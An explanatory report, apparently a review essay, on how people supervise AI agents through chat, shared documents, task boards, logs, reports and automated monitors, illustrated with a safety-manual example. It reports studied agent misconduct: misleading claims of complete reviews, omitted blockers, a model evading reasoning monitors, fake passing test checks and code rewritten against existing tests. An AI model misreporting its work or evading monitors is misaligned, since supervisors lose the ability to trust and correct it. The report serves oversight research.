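A supervisor who receives a long finished report from an agent is in a similar position to the prefilled group. The report saves them writing, but they have to absorb it all at once. People didn't check the AI's work very often with either version. Of the 2,992 messages to the assistant across all the interfaces, only 72 asked it to verify, correct or defend a claim.

Dropout makes the small gain less certain. The researchers could analyse data from fewer than half of the 1,712 people who entered the study, and completion rates varied between interfaces by more than chance would explain. The people who remained were similar in age, education and the other characteristics measured. But if less patient people gave up more often when given an extra analysis to read, the structured groups would have done better for that reason alone.

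The gain in the experiment may also owe more to the negotiators' professional checklist than to the document. People using chat alone did not receive the checklist's headings. A chat assistant that worked through the same headings might have done just as well, and a blank shared document might have done no better than chat. The structured versions also highlighted relevant passages in the case files, which the chat version did not. The experiment did not test these features separately, so it is unclear which of them produced the gain.

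A checklist could still be useful in a supervisor's workspace, because knowing a job well may not be enough to know what to ask an AI about it. Among people using chat, those with more negotiating experience did not ask for a wider range of analysis. But people may overlook whatever the checklist leaves out. Headings for figures, contact details and layout would remind someone supervising work on the manual to check these, but not to ask whether an evacuation route is still open.

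### Discussions attached to a document

The interface in *DocuTeam* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to anchored comments. It adds a group of AI agents to Notion, a document editor. The user gives each agent a role, such as a budget-conscious manager, and can drag agents onto a paragraph to start a discussion there. A small bubble beside the paragraph shows which agents are taking part and summarises the topic in one line. The agents also follow the user's edits and start discussions themselves when they judge that a change needs one. If they need to know the user's preference, the bubble gets a red border.

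In DocuTeam, the user writes and the agents comment, which reverses the usual roles of supervisor and agent. The user can drag a useful comment into the document, and the software adapts it to the surrounding text.

Twenty people each used DocuTeam for one event plan and a simpler version for another, with 30 minutes for each. The simpler version had the same discussion software, but the conversations took place in a side panel, concerned the document as a whole and began only when the user started them. The averages were:

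| Measure | Side panel | DocuTeam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to steer the discussion | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Words added or changed in the plan | 323 | 449 |
| Remarks from the discussion used in the plan | 9.0 | 12.3 |
| How specific the plan was, out of 5 | 2.28 | 3.25 |
| Perceived workload, out of 7 | 4.26 | 4.65 |

With DocuTeam, participants sent 46% fewer steering messages and changed 39% more words. Two experienced event planners, who didn't know which system had produced each plan, rated the DocuTeam plans as more specific, novel and relevant, but not significantly more workable. The participants were no more confident in their DocuTeam plans or satisfied with them, partly because the agents kept raising objections.

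The difference in workload was not statistically significant, but a study of 20 people could easily miss a moderate increase, and some participants described the amount of agent activity as overwhelming.

People may have sent fewer steering messages because each discussion was attached to a paragraph, so the agents already knew which one it was about, or because the agents were more active and started so many of the discussions. The study can't separate these two effects, and the interviews support both explanations. One participant said that after assigning agents to a paragraph, there was no need to think about how to steer them. Another said that the agents' unprompted discussions were a reason to look at the text again.

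In the experiment, all but two of the participants barely read the summaries, and several said that they wanted to follow the discussion itself. Many such designs assume that people would rather read summaries, and a different group in earlier workshops had asked for short ones so that they wouldn't have to read whole discussions. The participants in the experiment may have been more patient because they had only half an hour of discussion to follow.

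Participants were present throughout both experiments, with 15 minutes to prepare in the negotiation study and 30 minutes to write in the DocuTeam study. The results therefore cannot show whether comments help a supervisor who opens the manual after an agent has worked on it unattended overnight and finds changes in nine chapters.

### Editing while the agent works

*When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a person and an agent change the same thing at the same time. The researchers built an agent for the design program Figma that created web pages step by step on the designer's canvas, with a small figure marking where it was working. The ten professional designers who tried it could follow the agent's intentions without reading its reasoning, and several noticed early that it had misunderstood the task or that their own instructions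 were unclear.

But when the designers edited the page themselves, the agent sometimes undid their work. It could detect changes to the canvas but not who had made them, so it could mistake a designer's correction for its own error. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening.

The researchers then built CLEO, which keeps separate records of the person's actions and the agent's. After each step, CLEO decides whether a person's edit calls for a new plan or is independent work that it should leave alone. Twelve designers used it for a total of 255 requests. The figures below add up to more than 100% because a designer could do several of these things during one request:

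| What the designer did while CLEO worked | Share of requests |
|---|---|
| Watched | 70% |
| Turned to other work | 69% |
| Edited or copied parts of the design | 34% |
| Gave a spoken correction or a new task | 27% |
| Stopped the agent | 7% |

Some designers finished a part of the job that the agent had not yet reached. Others made a change themselves to show the agent what they wanted, especially for details that are hard to describe, such as spacing. They often discovered these preferences only when they saw the unfinished design, which supports Lauritzen's view that a supervisor can't settle everything in a plan.

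However, a demonstration can be ambiguous. If the supervisor changes "480 seconds" to "8 minutes" in one paragraph of the manual, the agent has to decide whether to convert all the other times as well. The supervisor could make this clear with a short comment beside the edit.

The study had no comparison group, so it describes what designers did with CLEO without showing that CLEO improved their work. It also relied on the designers being present. They made about 21 requests each in 70 minutes of work, so the average request can't have taken long. Web pages are also unusually well suited to this kind of supervision, because a misplaced button is obvious at a glance. In a long document, changing an evacuation time from eight minutes to ten looks much like any other edit, so an agent can do damage that nobody notices.

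### A task board that people and agents both edit

The boards in the previous section mainly helped agents coordinate with one another. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a board for a person and an agent. The agent, from the Japanese company NEC, works in a web browser. If the user agrees to be recorded, it also observes their ordinary browsing and turns what it learns into a task board, a calendar of past activity and a wiki of procedures, such as who has to approve what. The user and the agent can both edit these.

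The agent might infer from the user's browsing that a task is complete and propose changing its status on the board, which changes only if the user approves. In a demonstration, the user adds notes to a task and then asks the agent to find the most important task it can help with. The agent reads the board the user has just edited, so the user doesn't have to explain the priorities again in a chat.

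The researchers tested whether the wiki improved the agent's performance on office tasks such as filling in forms and ordering equipment. The agent completed about 51% of the tasks without the wiki, and up to 10 percentage points more with pages covering all six types of task. Its success rate on catalogue orders rose from about 75% to about 99% once the wiki held step-by-step instructions.

Those instructions came from recordings of successful agents, not people. People's browsing would include mistakes and interruptions, so the agent might learn bad habits from it. The design relies on users to correct such errors in the wiki, but the experiment had no users, so it couldn't test whether anyone would notice them. Approving each change to the board also adds to the user's work.

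### ChatGPT Space

OpenAI brought documents, people and agents together in a product called Space. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*, published on 29 September 2026, describes ChatGPT as "a shared surface where humans and agents can collaborate". The company's help centre describes Space as a place to create and organise pages, work with ChatGPT and collaborate on documents.

Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs*, reports that a page can hold text, images, charts, files and comments. People can edit it together and get help from ChatGPT, Codex or Dots (OpenAI's always-on agents). Previously, a team might draft something in ChatGPT, paste it into another program to collect colleagues' comments, and then return to the chatbot for another round, which separated the comments from the conversation that had produced the text.

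OpenAI first offered Space to subscribers on the Pro, Business and Enterprise plans. In October it added presentations, which teammates can edit in real time and discuss in shared comments, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Users can change text, images and charts directly or ask ChatGPT to do it. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* that OpenAI extended Space to the cheaper Plus plan in November.

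A team using Space can return to the page the next day, whereas a supervisor using Anthropic's merged version of Claude returns to a conversation. The page should make the current state of the work easier to find, and colleagues can see it without reading one another's chats.

These announcements don't establish that people supervise agents better in Space. Before trusting this or any similar product with the manual, a supervisor could test it by putting a comment on the table in chapter 4 that forbids changes, then starting a new session and asking the agent to bring every figure in the manual into line with the spreadsheet. If the agent changes the table, either it never received the comment or it didn't follow it. The supervisor would also see whether the agent's edits appear as suggestions or replace the old text.

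### Work spread over many systems

Publishing the new safety manual might involve emailing 40 site managers, removing the old PDF from the company's website, booking training sessions and ordering new signs. The manual would look the same whether the agent had done all of this or none of it. OpenAI sells agents for this kind of work. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that carry out long-running work across a team's tools, including writing code and preparing reports.

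For repeated jobs, Kozera recommends a document that describes the assignment. People would use chat to explore what the job involves, then write down what the agent should do and which event should start it. For instance, after a meeting with investors, an agent could prepare an update to the customer database and wait for approval. Writing the assignment down forces people to be clear, and they can revise it without searching through an old conversation. But the document records only what the agent is supposed to do, so the supervisor needs the proposed update, the database or a log to find out what the agent has done.

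Agents could instead use whatever tools are fastest, with the results brought together on one screen, as *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) suggests. The paper presents Affora, a set of rules and ready-made parts for building web pages that both people and agents can use. Agents may work too quickly for anyone to follow each step, so Gao proposes that the shared screen show what changed, what remains to be done, what failed and what people can still reverse. For the manual, it might report that the agent has sent 38 of the 40 emails, that two bounced, and that nobody can recall the sent ones.

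Affora's rules address a less obvious problem, which is that an agent may not perceive everything a person sees on a page. Many agents read a page's underlying code or a list of its controls. The rules tell designers to:

- keep the available choices, the current state and the results of actions on the page, so that they don't vanish after a moment;
- make the code match what the page visibly shows;
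- avoid hiding important information until somebody hovers over or expands something;
- use the same names for the same functions on every page;
- vary colours, type and layout freely, as long as the meaning stays clear.

An evacuation rule that appears only when the mouse hovers over a small icon would break the third of these rules, and an agent could easily miss it.

Gao tested agents on 60 common page components, such as menus and date pickers. Agents completed 91% of tasks with plain HTML, the basic language of web pages, but only 68% to 87% with eight popular libraries of ready-made components. On a separate set of tasks, applying Affora's rules raised the success rate from 77% to 100%. Giving the agent a file of written instructions worked equally well on those tasks, so an agent doesn't necessarily need to share a screen with people.

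The case for a shared screen therefore rests mostly on its benefit to the supervisor, which Gao presents as likely but did not test with people. A screen that checks the mail system and the website directly can show whether the emails went out and whether the old PDF is gone, but if the agent fills it in, the supervisor is again reading the agent's own account of the work.

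## What a supervisor can see and check

A supervisor can judge an agent's work from the agent's own report, the log of its actions, the product it changed, or an independent test, which is a check whose result doesn't depend on the agent's account. Each interface makes some of this evidence easier to reach than the rest:

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it misses | Where the supervisor finds it |
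|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The agent's account of what it did and why, and any questions it has | Whatever the agent left out or got wrong | The last message in a chat thread, or the agent's entries in a state file |
| Action log | The files it opened, the commands it ran and the errors it met | Whether those were the right actions | Further up the chat thread, or a monitoring screen |
| Changed product | Exactly what is different now | How the agent arrived at the change, and any work that changed nothing | An asset-centred workspace, or a diff |
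| Independent test | Whether the product meets a condition that somebody wrote down | Conditions that nobody wrote down | The automated checks on a pull request |

### A source file that would not open

Suppose that on day three the supervisor asks the agent to check every figure in the safety manual against its original source. The spreadsheet lists the source document for each of the manual's 140 figures. The April stair survey is the source for 23 of them, mostly stair widths and capacities.

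In the evening the agent reports that it has checked all 140 figures, and that they all match except the evacuation limit for the main building, which it left at eight minutes as instructed. The report is clear, and the exception makes it look careful. Without the routine entries, the log for the same period is:

```
19:02  open  floor_plans.pdf           ok
19:03  open  alarm_tests.xlsx          ok
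19:03  open  stair_survey_april.xlsx   ERROR: password required
19:04  open  figures.xlsx              ok
19:21  run   compare_figures           140 compared, 1 differs
19:22  send  report to supervisor      ok
```

The agent could not open the stair survey, so it compared those 23 figures with the copies in the spreadsheet. If somebody mistyped a stair width in the spreadsheet, the manual repeats the mistake and the figures still match. The agent need not have meant to mislead anyone. For example, compaction may have kept the result of the comparison but dropped the error from trying to open the survey.

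A supervisor can't tell from the manual whether the agent checked its figures. Checking a figure doesn't change it, so the diff is empty whether or not the agent checked anything. A diff also doesn't show attempts that agents abandon before they reach a pull request.

An automated test might not help either, because one that compares the manual with the spreadsheet would pass. A better test would read each figure from its original document and fail if a document didn't open, but somebody would have to anticipate that problem.

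Only the log shows the error, in one line among hundreds. That line doesn't show which figures the error affects, so the supervisor would have to look them up in the spreadsheet. A state file could make the gap more obvious if the plan had a separate item for each source document. The agent would then have to leave "Check figures against the stair survey" open or mark it as done, and the supervisor could catch a false "done" more easily than a missing sentence.

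### Logs that the agent writes

The log above comes from the harness, which records every tool call and its result whether or not the agent mentions them. Many products also show short descriptions of each step, which look like log entries but are closer to a report, because the model writes them as it goes.

Magentic-UI, a research system for supervising agents that operate a web browser, displays a written log of the agent's steps beside a live view of the browser and a series of screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study participant who used it to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two.

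The model's reasoning can help explain why an agent did something, but it is weaker evidence of what the agent did. Claude Fable 5 returns only a summary of its reasoning, according to Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*. In some of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its reasoning, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

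A product can also hide what the agent did report. According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*, the short notes that the model writes between tool calls reach the developer's program empty unless the developer changes a setting. If a product hides command output, the model may also run a command to "show" the user something the user never sees. So the agent might have written at 19:03 that the stair survey was locked, in a note that the supervisor's software did not display.

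### How often people notice an agent's mistakes

Few studies measure how often supervisors catch errors. Shome and colleagues studied Operator and Manus to find usability problems, using simple tasks that most participants completed. One problem they found was that the agents acted as if users trusted them without first showing that they deserved it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each. The participants in the first were employees of a large technology company who knew about agents but had never used Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at once, and could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. The researchers then checked the results of the attempts that did not run out of time or hit a technical fault:

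| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a particular pizza to an online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe website | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

Person and agent together got 16 of 31 attempts wrong. The most common error in the aquarium task, which occurred in six attempts, was that the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although the aquarium has a separate price for state residents. Only two people noticed, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

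Some participants noticed a warning sign but chose not to act on it. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and thought five was probably enough. Accepting five may be sensible, but a person can make that decision only if they know a recipe is missing.

In the second study, 12 participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first, returned to a finished run and judged whether the answer was right. The researchers prepared three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's steps in order. A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links to screenshots. A checklist showed which of the task's requirements the agent had met, followed by the assumptions it had made.

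| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". But an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread one page. Unlike a flowchart, which draws attention to the plan, the checklist draws attention to the requirements the answer must meet.

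The ranking is tentative, because each design was tested with different tasks and each figure for wrong answers rests on about two dozen judgements. The checklist also had a weakness that would matter for the safety manual. Where the log differed from what had happened, the researchers followed the log, so a requirement got a tick if the agent had recorded it as complete. A checklist made this way from the agent's account of its work on the manual would have a tick beside "check every figure", whether or not the agent had checked them all.

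The agent in the second study ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the results are a poor guide to how often current agents make mistakes. They are more informative about how people judge a plausible answer.

The third study tested a new interface built around requirements and assumptions and connected more closely to the agent's steps. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, by about 0.65 standard deviations. But their overall accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations), and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (0.85). These estimates are rough because the study had only 12 participants, but the rise in confidence is a reason to test such interfaces on wrong answers before relying on them, since participants' satisfaction would not reveal the problem.

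*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee agents that use computers. The choice of method had a larger effect on how many problematic actions users were exposed to than on their ability to correct those actions.

People doing their ordinary work have less reason to check carefully than study participants whose only job is to find errors. One software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they often approve an agent's requests without much thought because they are rushing to deliver something. Another said that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

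### AgentGUI and its automated manager

*AgentGUI* takes a different approach, displaying the whole log in several forms instead of summarising it. Its opening screen is a pixel-art office in which each agent has a desk. Behind each desk, the supervisor can view the same run as:

- an activity feed that separates reasoning, tool requests and results;
- a timeline of how long the agent spent on each activity;
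- a console with the commands and their output;
- a technical record of each call to the model.

Another tab previews the files the agent has made, so the supervisor can compare them with the log without leaving the program. The supervisor can also interrupt the agent with a message or edit its task, and the agent reviews the message or edit at the end of its current turn.

Eight people tested how well AgentGUI helps someone understand a finished run. In one run an agent had trained a model to classify medical images, and in another it had refined a prompt for answering medical exam questions. Each participant answered 14 or 15 questions about each run, such as what files the agent had produced, using AgentGUI for one run and the agent's standard dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI they averaged 90 seconds per question and answered 93% correctly, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with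 the dashboard. One score of 50% with the dashboard accounts for part of the difference in accuracy.

The researchers told participants where to look and, through their questions, what to look for. Someone who was asked whether the agent had opened the stair survey would probably find the answer quickly in AgentGUI, but the supervisor in the example has no reason to ask that question.

AgentGUI's automated manager is a second model that reviews an agent's work on request, or at set intervals when the agent is idle and its task isn't yet marked as solved. It breaks the task into criteria it can verify, then gathers evidence from the log and the agent's files, judges each criterion against that evidence and writes an audit report. If it finds the work complete, it marks the session as solved. Otherwise, it sends the agent back to work with the report as guidance.

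If the audit criteria require the agent to have read each figure in its original source, the manager should find the error at 19:03, but if they require only that the agent compared all 140 figures, the work passes. A supervisor short of time could therefore start with the list of criteria in the audit report.

The developers tested the manager on a synthetic patient chart of 98 files, from which an agent had to produce 15 new files. Four small Qwen models did the work, with 50 runs each, and a larger Qwen model audited the runs that were incomplete:

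| Size of the working model | Completion before the audit | Completion after one audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 10% | 26% |
| 2 billion | 54% | 70% |
| 4 billion | 44% | 78% |
| 9 billion | 92% | 98% |

The audits accounted for at most 1% of the tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model improved most, probably because it tended to try to save files to a location that its sandbox blocked. It had done some of the work, but the files did not exist until the audit flagged them as missing.

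However, a missing file is easy to detect. The scoring program checked only whether the 15 files existed, not whether their contents were right. The manager also reviewed only unfinished work, so the experiment can't show how often it would approve a complete set of files with wrong numbers. Using a separate model is still sensible, as it was in Anthropic's harness with a separate evaluator.

### Decisions the agent never mentioned

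Sometimes an agent completes the task and passes every test, but makes a choice that the supervisor would have wanted to know about. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drops incomplete records before analysing a dataset. This can be reasonable, but it changes which people or events the analysis describes.

They built a benchmark to test whether AI monitors can spot such choices in software projects. One part contains 500 deliberate changes to documented behaviour, five in each project, and the existing tests pass with every one of them in place. One illustrative change is to a program that scores answers. The documentation says an answer must match the correct one exactly, but the changed program also accepts answers with a similar meaning and still prints a score that looks normal.

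Another part uses 100 real coding sessions in which the user objected to one of the agent's decisions. The monitor receives only the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it. In one example, the agent's clean-up step risks deleting saved data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues tested eight models as monitors. On the real sessions, none scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of the three measures. The researchers also developed a method that groups each action with the request behind it and the response that followed, and keeps links to the original log. The method helped in most comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5's scores on the real sessions rose by 0.10 to 0.12, though another model's fell slightly on two measures.

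A monitor like this could help a supervisor decide which parts of a long log to read first. But at these scores, a supervisor can't conclude from an empty list of flags that the agent made no decisions worth checking.

### How developers get models to report problems

The agent's report is weak evidence, but its quality still matters because it is usually the first thing a supervisor reads, and often the only thing. How a model reports can also change from one version to the next.

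OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The password on the stair survey is an obstacle of this kind. On most alignment tests the models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. A model can therefore act better than its predecessor while giving a less complete account of its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception".

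OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. These instructions are part of the harness, so a company that runs the same models in its own software may have to write and test similar instructions.

For Fable 5, Anthropic suggests that developers tell the model to check every claim in a progress report against a tool result from the same session, identify anything it has not verified, and report any step it skipped. In the company's tests, this instruction nearly eliminated invented status reports, even on tasks designed to produce them. It might not be enough for the safety manual, because the agent does have a tool result for all 140 figures but wrongly calls a comparison with the spreadsheet a check against the source.

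The same guide notes that an accurate report can be hard to follow, because during a long run the model may develop its own abbreviations and labels, then use them in a final message to someone who saw none of the work. Anthropic recommends that the message start with the outcome, then give the one or two things the agent needs from the person, explaining each as if it were new to them. The guide also describes a tool that lets the agent send the supervisor a message word for word without ending its turn.

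The advice has changed somewhat with each new version. Fable 5.1 writes fewer updates during long turns than Fable 5, and its final message may cover only the last step, so Anthropic suggests asking for a short recap that makes sense on its own. If one part of a task is blocked, the model should finish the rest and state exactly what it left out and why.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* still has sections on agents that appear silent during long turns and on making final reports easy to follow. It also warns that the model sometimes stops before finishing, for instance at an ordinary obstacle like a timeout, and that it then ends its turn with a list of the remaining work. This is inconvenient, but the supervisor at least learns about the obstacle.

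The companies' general rules for their models also call for candid reporting. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from the model, says Claude should be honest about what it did and did not do and how confident it is. It adds that Claude may have to take active steps to let people oversee its work because it works so quickly. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, says the assistant should make clear any way it may be falling short of a request. These documents state what the companies intend, and the November test results show that a model can fall short of it.

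For the manual, a report that followed this advice might read:

> I checked 117 of the 140 figures against their original sources. I couldn't open the April stair survey because it needs a password, so I compared the other 23 figures only with the spreadsheet. Could you send me the password or an unlocked copy?

The supervisor now knows which claim to rely on and what to do next, and doesn't have to open the log to find out.

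### Why an analysis needs more than a diff

A supervisor can check some code without reading most of the report or the log. Suppose the script that builds the manual numbers the first page 0, and the agent changes one line so that counting starts at 1. The diff shows the entire change, and the supervisor can run the script and look at the page numbers. The agent's reasons for writing the line don't affect what it does.

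This works because the change is small, the reviewer understands the surrounding code and the result is easy to test. A passing test proves little when it doesn't cover the behaviour that changed, as the 500 altered behaviours in the benchmark by Sun and colleagues show. In those cases the reviewer has to compare the diff with the documentation.

A financial analysis depends on much that a diff doesn't contain. Suppose the supervisor also asks the agent whether the company should spend $500,000 on a new alarm system that would save $80,000 a year for ten years. Money saved in future is worth less than money today, so the agent reduces each year's saving by a discount rate. The present value of the savings is

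80,000 × (1 − (1 + r)^−10) / r

where r is the discount rate. At 5%, the savings are worth about $618,000, and the company gains $118,000 by buying the system. At 10%, they are worth about $492,000, and it loses $8,000. A diff would show that a cell had changed from 5% to 10%, but not which rate is right for this company.

The $80,000 saving also needs checking. The figure might come from the company's own maintenance bills or from the alarm manufacturer's brochure, and the cell would look the same either way. If the agent left out two sites because their bills were incomplete, the spreadsheet may not mention them. Rerunning the calculation would confirm the arithmetic but wouldn't reveal either problem. The aquarium task carried the same risk on a smaller scale, since an agent could add up the ticket prices correctly and still get the wrong answer if one price was an estimate.

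To check the recommendation, the supervisor needs to see:

- the source of each input, preferably with a link to the relevant page or cell;
- any data that the agent excluded, and the reason;
- the assumptions it made, and how the answer changes under other reasonable ones;
- anything it looked for and could not find.

Participants in the study of summary designs asked for much of this. They praised the list of assumptions, and some used it to find errors. One ranked the checklist first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other designs made the results seem more certain than they were.

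An asset-centred workspace can hold some of this information next to the figures. For example, a comment on the $80,000 cell can link to the maintenance bills. The two missing sites have no cells to comment on, so the agent has to record its decision about them in a written note alongside the analysis.

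## When the saved record is wrong

A mistake an agent makes in one chat often doesn't carry over to the next. But if the agent misreads an evacuation limit and saves the wrong limit in a state file, it will read that limit at the start of every later session, and the error will look the same as the correct entries.

### How one wrong figure spreads

Suppose the supervisor has confirmed that the evacuation limit for the main building is eight minutes, but nobody has corrected the spreadsheet, which still gives ten. An agent adds a list of key figures to the state file so that later sessions won't have to open the spreadsheet, and copies the ten-minute limit into it. The next session uses that limit in a training exercise in chapter 7 and a notice for visitors in chapter 9. The rule about chapter 4 doesn't prevent this because it covers only that chapter.

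The supervisor spots the mistake in the exercise and corrects it by hand. A later session then checks the chapters against the list, finds that chapter 7 doesn't match, and changes it back:

| Event | Chapter 4 | State file | Chapter 7 | Chapter 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent adds the key figures | 8 | 10 | – | – |
| The next session writes the exercise and the notice | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The supervisor corrects the exercise | 8 | 10 | 8 | 10 |
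| A later session checks the chapters against the list | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Correcting the state file too would have prevented the reversal. But chapter 9 would still be wrong, and the next agent to rebuild the list from the spreadsheet would bring back the ten-minute figure. The error has also been copied so often that four places now give ten minutes and only chapter 4 gives eight, so an agent that went by the majority would conclude that chapter 4 was wrong.

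*MemDoctor* (2026) tested agent memory by planting errors in the saved records of a small open model. Altered values raised the rate of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers quoted the altered record. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the altered values were still in memory. Without feedback, the model detected no error in two thirds of these cases. With feedback, it mostly attributed the error to how it had composed the answer, because the record appeared to support that answer.

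Larger models may be better at noticing that a memory is no longer valid, but they are probably not reliable. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites a test of this in which the best models scored only about 55%.

An agent can also save a false lesson drawn from a wrong entry. After changing chapter 7 back, it might record that "the key figures override the chapters". *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) calls this error reproduction, where a faulty rule shapes later work and the agent then derives new rules from that work. Deleting the original entry would not remove the new rule.

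Errors in the saved record can do harm even if the agent saves nothing new. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), researchers added noise to a driving agent's stored examples. Its performance fell rapidly within 500 runs, although its memory stayed fixed.

### Entries that have gone out of date

Many wrong entries were right when written. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a census that found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular repositories. It also cites Treude and Baltes, who checked 356 repositories and found that 23.0% had references to code that no longer existed. Their check covered only names of code elements, so it would have missed an outdated number or policy.

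*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that in 441 company repositories, 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since they were first committed. Well-maintained projects also have outdated files. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its AI configuration files still listed version 18 for 13 days.

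Xu and Wu tested what agents do when a file and the code disagree. They built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file asked for one convention and all the existing code used another. Each agent added a feature to every project twice, and then did so again with an extra sentence in the user's own instruction file, telling it to follow the existing code in such conflicts and report them:

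| | Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 | Codex with GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that followed the outdated file | 86.4% | 93.9% |
| Runs that reported the conflict | 79 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code to match the file | 0 of 80 | 20 of 80 |
| Choices that followed the code, with the extra sentence | 94.4% | 88.3% |

When Codex rewrote existing code, the project's original tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. Claude Code almost always noticed the conflict but still followed the file.

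Xu and Wu attribute this to how the model receives the two sources. The harness presents the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the output of a tool. Developers train models to give instructions priority over tool output, so that text on a web page can't take control of an agent. As a result, the model also gives an outdated description in an instruction file priority over the current code.

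Adding the extra sentence is an easy fix, but the file was the outdated source in all 40 projects. For the safety manual, a similar rule to trust the chapters over the state file would have preserved the supervisor's correction in chapter 7, but also the wrong limit in chapter 9. It would also have made it hard to update any chapter with the April figures. Xu and Wu's distinction between rules and descriptions is more widely useful. The agent should follow a rule such as "Do not change chapter 4", but it can check a description such as "The limit is ten minutes" against its source.

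Sometimes an outdated entry does little harm and goes unnoticed for that reason. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) took three outdated instructions from real repositories and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 fix bugs with each instruction left as it was, corrected or removed. One instruction gave a command for running tests in a folder that no longer existed. The agents used the command in 78 of 80 runs. They still fixed the bug in nearly every run, though Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls.

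More worryingly, in 19 of its 40 runs with the outdated command, Sonnet first checked the fix with a command that ran no tests. It had shortened the output in a way that made the computer report success. Sonnet usually recovered within a few calls.

But the agents rarely told anyone. They acted on an outdated instruction in 133 runs and mentioned the problem in the final reply in only 21 of them. None corrected the file or suggested that somebody else should. Leaving the file alone was reasonable because the prompt asked them only to fix a bug, but an agent in the next session would find the same outdated instruction.

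Deleting an outdated entry is quicker than correcting it, but the correct information is still missing. When Mehtiyev and colleagues removed an outdated procedure for adding a component, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs, compared with none when they had the corrected version. *StateWise* (2026) similarly found that removing a corrupted memory reduced the harm but left the agent without information it needed for the task.

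*Accretive Editing* (Fuller, 2026) describes AI tools that add a correction to an outdated statement instead of replacing it. An agent asked to correct the key figures might write "The limit is eight minutes, not ten as previously stated", and the ten could then end up in a later summary. Fuller recommends telling the model that the result should read as if it had been right from the start. This has reduced the problem but not eliminated it. In a repository, the old value belongs in the Git history, where the supervisor can find it and agents in later sessions won't mistake it for the current one.

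### Tasks marked done that are not

Once an agent has marked a task as done, nobody is likely to reopen it unless something visibly breaks.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstate what they have done. The researchers gave 12 models five review jobs, such as checking mathematical proofs before sign-off or auditing a billing service for security flaws. The files fitted in every model's context window, and the agents had working tools. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line that appeared only in that file.

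By that lenient standard, agents failed to open every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response was misleading, because the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. The results for five of the models were:

| Model | Reviews in which it opened every file | Incomplete reviews with a misleading response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% |
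| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 95% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% |

Fable 5 opened every file more often than the other models did, but when it skipped any, it was more likely than Opus 5 to mislead. The study doesn't cover models released since, such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Improvement may not be steady, since OpenAI found that its own November models more often left out obstacles in two tests.

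The false claims also hid defects that the researchers had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

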